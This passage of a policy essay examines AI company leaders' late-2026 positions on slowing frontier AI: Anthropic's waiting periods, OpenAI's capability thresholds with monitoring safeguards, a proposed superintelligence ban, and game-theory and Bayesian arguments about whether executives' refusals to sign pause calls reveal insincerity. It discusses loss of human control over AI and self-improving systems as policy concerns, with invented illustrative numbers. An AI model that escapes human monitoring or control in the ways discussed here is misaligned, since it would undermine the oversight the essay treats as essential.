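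Lifland instead concluded from that problem that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume work as slowly as it could without losing the race. He also preferred limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because waiting periods leave most of that research running.

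Häggström wanted Anthropic to go further without any agreement. He objected that Amodei would adopt the longer wait only if competitors had to as well, and argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay this, unconditionally. This was part of a wider debate that autumn over whether Anthropic and OpenAI should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a unilateral stop, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin criticised his argument.

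Whether Häggström is right depends on what competitors would do next. If they soon produced equally dangerous models, Anthropic's sacrifice would gain little time. But Amodei could have tried a 60-day wait for one model and gone back to 14 days if the company fell too far behind. His reluctance to do even that makes 14 days look like the limit of what Anthropic was willing to lose, though he left room to increase it.

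### Who checks, and who benefits

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches objected to the delay on the practical grounds that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and that the company alone would decide when its safety work was good enough to start. The post accepted that something had probably moved, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the prospectus said the delay was to protect the model from theft, while Amodei later gave alignment equal prominence. The October disclosure also meant that part of the 30 November announcement was already public.

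Embedded evaluators could in principle answer this objection. METR had already worked inside Anthropic. It reported in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. That gives Amodei's claim of acceleration some outside support. However, METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Amodei also had not said that anyone would check compliance with the 14-day wait. Someone would have to decide which research counts as safety work, because safety work is exempt.

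The timing made some readers suspicious, because Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, raising about $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because it joined a major index, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. But they plainly tolerated it, even though Amodei had complained in 2025 that financial interests opposed even slight restraint.

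Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, opposed the law for a different reason. He complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also thought rules for frontier companies would favour established ones, which can pay for lawyers. Amodei would apply his rules only at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a company trying to catch up would face the same costs as Anthropic with much less money.

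A leaked draft bill makes it harder to tell what Anthropic would accept in practice. Tech Trenches reports that in October the company was promoting the bill, under which only the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change that language, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas.

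Mowshowitz supported Amodei on that point and on keeping companies legally liable for harm (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). But he doubted Amodei's underlying belief that careful operations and moderate caution could make the risk very small. Amodei wanted Anthropic to set a good example by leading the field, and Mowshowitz objected that this also encouraged the others to race. If he and Lifland are right that nobody is close to knowing how to control superintelligence, better procedures will not be enough.

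### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman said the first test should be whether people could still monitor the models.

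In support of the limits, Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building such an AI. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

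OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word. If it gives the words that actually follow probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures over time.

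In 2023 Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause. OpenAI had now named a possible measure, perplexity, though it still gave no number for any threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without an equally large change in its score. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on internal code.

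Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits. Diario TI contrasted their reliance on standards shared between companies with Amodei's preference for law. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one, so the two plans might be combined, with a regulator applying standards the companies had helped develop.

OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. This comes close to the first condition in the superintelligence statement. It also goes further than OpenAI's position in November 2025, which applied a similar standard only to deployment. But OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and would stop at a threshold only if it lacked the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would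 also require the public to agree before anyone built superintelligence, while under OpenAI's it is unclear who could say no.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose title is much closer to the 2025 statement than to either company's plan. Altman and Brockman did not mention the bill on 30 November. Mowshowitz lists the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as Amodei's requests to Congress, but these come from Amodei's discussion of how to restrain China. Amodei's objections to stopping AI would also apply to a ban, at least one that did not bind China. He and the two members of Congress might still agree on prohibiting AI that builds its successors with no human involvement.

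### Positions by December 2026

| Executive | Latest known position | A halt to training, as requested in 2023 | A conditional ban on superintelligence, as requested in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A slower pace, with waiting periods and power to block unsafe models in law | Opposes a general pause; would let the government stop particular training runs | Did not sign; wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement |
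| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required at each threshold | Does not ask for one; OpenAI paused its most capable models alone in September | Did not sign; accepts control as a condition but wants to keep building smarter AI |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed with Amodei's September essay in three words | Signed in 2023; has not renewed the request in these replies | Did not sign |
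| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind and Alphabet | Approves of the direction of Amodei's plan; wants a standards body | Would probably support one that every company and country joined, as he said in January | Did not sign |
| Sundar Pichai, Google and Alphabet | No reply to Amodei reported | Declined to commit to one in 2023 | Did not sign |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposes a coordinated slowdown | Did not sign | Did not sign |
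| Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | No reply to Amodei reported | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Emad Mostaque, formerly Stability AI | No newer position reported | Signed, with doubts about the six months | Signed |

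## Does refusing the two calls contradict signing the extinction statement?

Critics have accused AI executives of hypocrisy since the day the extinction statement came out. Pixel Envy believed the researchers and academics who signed it but not the executives, who were calling AI a threat to civilisation while rapidly releasing more of it. Because the executives did not sign either call for a halt, critics can make the accusation more precise:

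1. The executives said that AI could cause human extinction.
2. Someone who believed this would support a halt.
3. They did not support one.
4. Therefore they do not believe it, or they believe it and do not act on it.

This argument applies fully only to Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman, who signed the extinction statement and neither of the two calls. Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg signed none of the three texts, so their conduct doesn't contradict anything they signed. Mostaque signed all three, and Musk signed only the pause letter.

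The four did not strictly contradict themselves, because a person can think that the risk of extinction deserves priority and also that a particular halt would not reduce it. It is also a little too strong to say that they did not support a halt, since a person can decline to sign a call for one without opposing every halt. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would probably support a pause that everyone joined.

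People disagree mostly about whether someone who believed in the danger would support a halt. A sincerely worried executive might have declined to sign either call because he preferred another remedy, feared being the only one to stop, or had obligations to investors and under antitrust law. The executives may instead have signed the extinction statement for publicity, in which case the critics are right.

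### Disagreement about the remedy

Some people who fear a machine that could take over the world want to build a safe one first, while others want to prevent anyone from building one, at least until the danger is clearer. Grace (2022) described both responses in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, three months before the pause letter, and thought prevention obviously deserved consideration. An executive who chose to build could be just as frightened as a campaigner for prevention. He might reason, as Time summarised the worry, that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one could end up in charge of the future.

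This position is coherent, but it is convenient for anyone who runs an AI company. Each chief executive can believe that his own lab is safer than the others, but they can't all be right.

The best reply to the critics is that signing a call means endorsing its particular plan, which may be unworkable. Some people with no AI company to protect have refused for this reason. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi wrote that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He signed the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement, but declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed. He later regretted even having been glad that it existed, because opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple wrote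 that they had also held off on earlier appeals for a pause, although they had helped fund research on the risk for several years.

These cases show that a worried person can refuse to sign a pause letter. They are less help to an executive who refused both calls, because all three people eventually signed the superintelligence statement.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a similar objection to that statement. He argued that any attempt to turn it into an actual policy "would not feel nice to sign", since stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global authority with enormous power. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the provision allowing it once it was proven safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule.

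Scott Alexander replied that people can first make it widely known that they share an aim and work out the plan afterwards. Max Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour. He said its supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Ball is right about that difference, but Tegmark only needed to show that people can reasonably support a demand before anyone has drafted the law. The four executives had already signed the extinction statement, which was also vague, so vagueness alone is a poor reason for them to reject the prohibition. They could still argue that a vague prohibition is more dangerous than a vague priority because a government might try to enforce the prohibition.

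### Fear of stopping alone

The fear that rivals would continue is a good reason to refuse a unilateral pause, but a much weaker reason not to sign either call, because both asked everyone to act. An executive could have signed and added that his company would stop when the others did.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. It follows *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher. Two companies each choose whether to pause or build superintelligence. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *p*, which is a catastrophe for both.

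Suppose winning safely is worth 10, losing to a safe rival is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −90. The loss is smaller than the gain because the loser still gets some of the technology's benefits. If both companies pause, each gets 0. If both build, a company's average payoff is 2.5(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, where 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5. The table gives the payoffs as two different executives would calculate them.

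| What the companies do | Executive who sees no risk (*p* = 0) | Executive who sees a 20% risk (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| His company builds, the rival pauses | 10 | −10 |
| His company pauses, the rival builds | −5 | −22 |
| Both build | 2.5 | −16 |

If the rival will build regardless, the executive who sees no risk prefers building (2.5) to pausing (−5), and so does the worried executive (−16 to −22). Both refuse to pause alone, so an outsider can't tell from the refusal which of them is worried. In this model, building beats pausing alone by 7.5(1 − *p*), so even an executive who was almost certain of catastrophe would refuse to stop alone.

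Now suppose each executive can promise to stop if the rival also stops, and inspectors can check that both do. If the rival refuses, both companies build as before, and the executive who made the promise is no worse off. If the rival accepts, the worried executive gets 0 instead of −16, while the one who sees no risk gets 0 instead of 2.5. Only the unworried executive has a reason to refuse, so outsiders can learn more from a refusal of a conditional pause than from a refusal of a unilateral one.

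With these payoffs, an executive prefers a joint pause to a race if he puts the risk above about 2.7%. Between 2.7% and 10%, he would do even better by secretly building while his rival paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a joint pause needs enforcement. Above 10%, he no longer gains by cheating, and the situation becomes a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

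The 10% threshold comes from the post's formula, *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible".

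One objection to a joint pause is that nobody can be sure a rival has stopped. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be very unstable in a close race because "breakout" would be too easy. In the model, an honest executive who sees a 20% risk gets −22 if the rival cheats and −16 if there is no agreement, so he should accept a joint pause unless he is distrustful enough to put the chance of cheating above 16/22, or about 73%. For an executive who sees a 5% risk, the threshold is only about 23%, so he could reasonably reject an agreement without inspection.

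The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The post acknowledges that if the loser's AI could cause one too, pausing alone might be sensible when the risk is high. In that case, an executive's refusal to pause alone would be some evidence of what they believe.

Researchers have reached similar conclusions about countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which cooperation serves both sides if each can trust the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and calculates how bad losing control would have to be for a state to pause alongside its rival, or to pause even if the rival kept racing. In some of its scenarios, a clear leader pauses alone because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker state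 races to catch up.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised both calls. It is about governments, which can make and enforce laws, so it supports the argument about companies only by analogy.

Signing either call would not have amounted to a formal offer of a conditional pause, because neither text set out terms that rivals could accept. We therefore learn more from the executives not signing than we would from a refusal to stop unilaterally, but less than if one of them had turned down a rival's offer to stop under inspection. No rival is known to have made such an offer.

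An executive's personal interests may also differ from those in the table. One reader of the post pointed out that rapid progress towards superintelligence could let someone live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An executive who hoped for this might sincerely fear catastrophe and still not want anyone to pause.

### Investors and antitrust law

Stuart Russell, who signed both calls, has defended the executives' sincerity. "Each of the CEOs of the main AI companies, I believe, wants to disarm," he said at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He thought none of them could do it "unilaterally", because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). He added that some had said so publicly and others had told him privately (The Jakarta Post, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, 2026).

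Russell's account resembles Tegmark's from 2023 and has the same weakness, because Russell wants a halt and did not name the executives who spoke to him privately. Still, similar accounts from two people are better evidence than one account.

Investor pressure, like fear of rivals, mainly explains why a company would not stop alone. A joint halt would affect competitors too, and signing a statement would not by itself stop anything. Signing might have made fundraising harder, which would have mattered to Suleyman in 2023, when his start-up was raising $1.3 billion. Hassabis answered to Pichai rather than directly to investors, so he may have needed permission more than courage. But investors are not always as hostile to delays as Russell suggests, since they tolerated Anthropic's postponement of a training run in November 2026.

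Antitrust law, which Amodei raised in September 2026, is a more technical obstacle. It is relevant to the pause letter, which asked the labs to stop together. But US law generally allows competitors to petition the government jointly, so antitrust is a poor reason not to sign a call for a legal prohibition. None of the four is known to have cited it as a reason for not signing either document.

An executive may also think his duty to investors comes before his fear of extinction. In that case he is not lying about the fear, but critics can fairly say that he does not act on it. Karpf (2026) made this criticism of Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepting that his concern was genuine but adding that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

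### Publicity

If the executives signed the extinction statement to promote their products, their avoidance of the two calls is unsurprising. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Emily Bender thought the warning was a distraction. She compared the executives to people who shout "Look a monster!" so that nobody will notice their companies' data theft and energy use. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* stressed that the executives had signed voluntarily and observed that they now seemed baffled when the public believed them.

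Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* tested this explanation against what the heads of other large technology companies say. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, more of them should be talking about it. Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Asked in a 2016 interview whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

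That is good evidence against an industry-wide publicity campaign, but weaker evidence about the four signatories. A young company seeking attention and money may benefit from alarming claims that would do nothing for Microsoft except worry its customers.

Altman's record doesn't fit either view neatly. In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". His early warnings therefore can't have been advertising for ChatGPT. But in an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not actually think everyone was going to go extinct. If he became less worried as his company grew, or merely talked as though he had, his May 2023 signature is a poor guide to what he believed later.

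David Krueger, who first proposed the extinction statement, told a committee of the Canadian Parliament that the idea that concern about extinction is a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He acknowledged in the same testimony, available on openparliament.ca, that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But he thought they were mainly desperate, because they expected to build something frightening within a few years and wanted somebody to defuse the race, but generally didn't believe anyone could.

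Krueger's history shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't prove that any particular executive shares it. An unnamed employee of a leading company gave slightly more direct evidence, telling Obsolete that the founders' worry was "usually" genuine. The employee had discussed it in private with "basically everyone relevant" and so was in a good position to know, but may also have wanted to think well of colleagues.

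Commentators judge Amodei the most favourably of the four men, so a single verdict on all of them would be careless. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thought Amodei "mostly honest" because he had called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any. Karpf also believed Amodei, despite opposing his plan, but did not believe Altman or Musk.

### What a signature can reveal

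Researchers who study signalling ask what a person loses by sending a message he does not mean. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, regards a pledge as credible if the person who makes it will suffer political, reputational or financial losses for breaking it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the action that should go with it.

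A chief executive could very easily sign the extinction statement without meaning it, because it calls for no particular action. Signing the pause letter insincerely would have been much harder for the head of a frontier AI company, who would have been asking their own company to pause.

A frontier AI chief executive's signature on the pause letter would have been strong evidence that they were worried. Not signing is weaker evidence that they weren't, because what executives stood to lose by signing would have deterred some of the worried ones as well as nearly all of the unworried ones.

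A signature is also an imprecise measure of agreement with a text. Benjamin Rosman, one of the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." He weighed it up and found that it matched his beliefs on average. An executive who declined to sign because of one bad clause applied a stricter standard than Rosman, but also had more to lose if people took that clause literally.

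### Updating a belief with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the two pieces of evidence. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real executive.

Assume a 50% prior probability that an executive is sincerely worried about extinction. If a worried executive would sign the extinction statement with 80% probability and an unworried one with 40% probability, a signature is twice as likely from a worried executive. Signing therefore raises the probability that the executive is worried from 50% to about 67%.

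Next, he does not sign a call for a pause. Suppose the probability of this is 0.8 if he is worried and 0.95 if he is not. Multiplying the odds by 0.8/0.95 gives about 1.68 to 1, or a 63% probability that he is worried. The refusal barely changes the estimate, because most worried executives would have refused too.

A critic might think that a worried executive would decline to sign only 30% of the time. The odds that he is worried would then be 2 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.63 to 1, and the probability would fall to 39%.

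| Chance that a worried executive would not sign | Probability that he is worried, after both observations |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% |
| 0.475 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 39% |

With the other numbers fixed, the two sides disagree only about how often a sincerely worried executive would refuse to sign the calls. Defenders think he usually would, because the plans were flawed and signing would have been damaging for someone in his position. Critics think he rarely would, because both calls asked everyone to stop and he could have attached conditions. Someone who considers the extinction statement pure publicity would also raise the 0.4, which makes that signature weaker evidence but doesn't change how much the refusal counts as evidence.

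The four executives signed neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 call, but the two refusals are not independent. An executive who thought a halt was impossible in 2023 would probably refuse to sign in 2025 for the same reason, so the second refusal should count for less than the first. Applying the same factor again for the second refusal would lower the probability too much, from 39% to about 17% with a factor of 0.3 and from 63% to 59% with a factor of 0.8.

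### Musk as a check

Musk's record shows that signatures do not reliably indicate whether an executive was worried about AI or ready to stop building it. He did not sign the extinction statement, though he has warned about AI for more than a decade and in 2025 put the chance of annihilation at 20%. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, when he had just registered a competing company.

The invented numbers also work poorly for Musk. In the first set, a worried executive signs a pause letter with probability 0.2 and an unworried one with probability 0.05, so Musk's signature multiplies the odds that he is worried by 4. His absence from the extinction statement divides them by 3. The resulting probability is 57%, slightly lower than the 63% for someone with Altman's record. Few people who have followed the two men would conclude from this that Altman is more worried.

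The arithmetic goes wrong partly because Musk may have had reasons unrelated to his beliefs for not signing the extinction statement. It also assumes that an unworried executive would almost never sign a call for a pause, which is reasonable for the head of OpenAI in 2023 but less so for someone who wanted to catch up with OpenAI. If an unworried competitor were as likely to sign as a worried one, with probability 0.2, Musk's signature would not be evidence of whether he was worried, and the result would fall to 25%.

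Musk's later conduct is more informative. He signed the 2023 pause letter, when xAI had no model, but not the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, when xAI was a leading developer. The comparison isn't exact, because the two texts asked for different things. But he was apparently still afraid, and his company had much more to lose. Defenders can take this as a sign that worried frontier executives often don't sign such calls, which supports a number closer to 0.8. Critics can reply that, if so, the executives' fear does little to protect the public.
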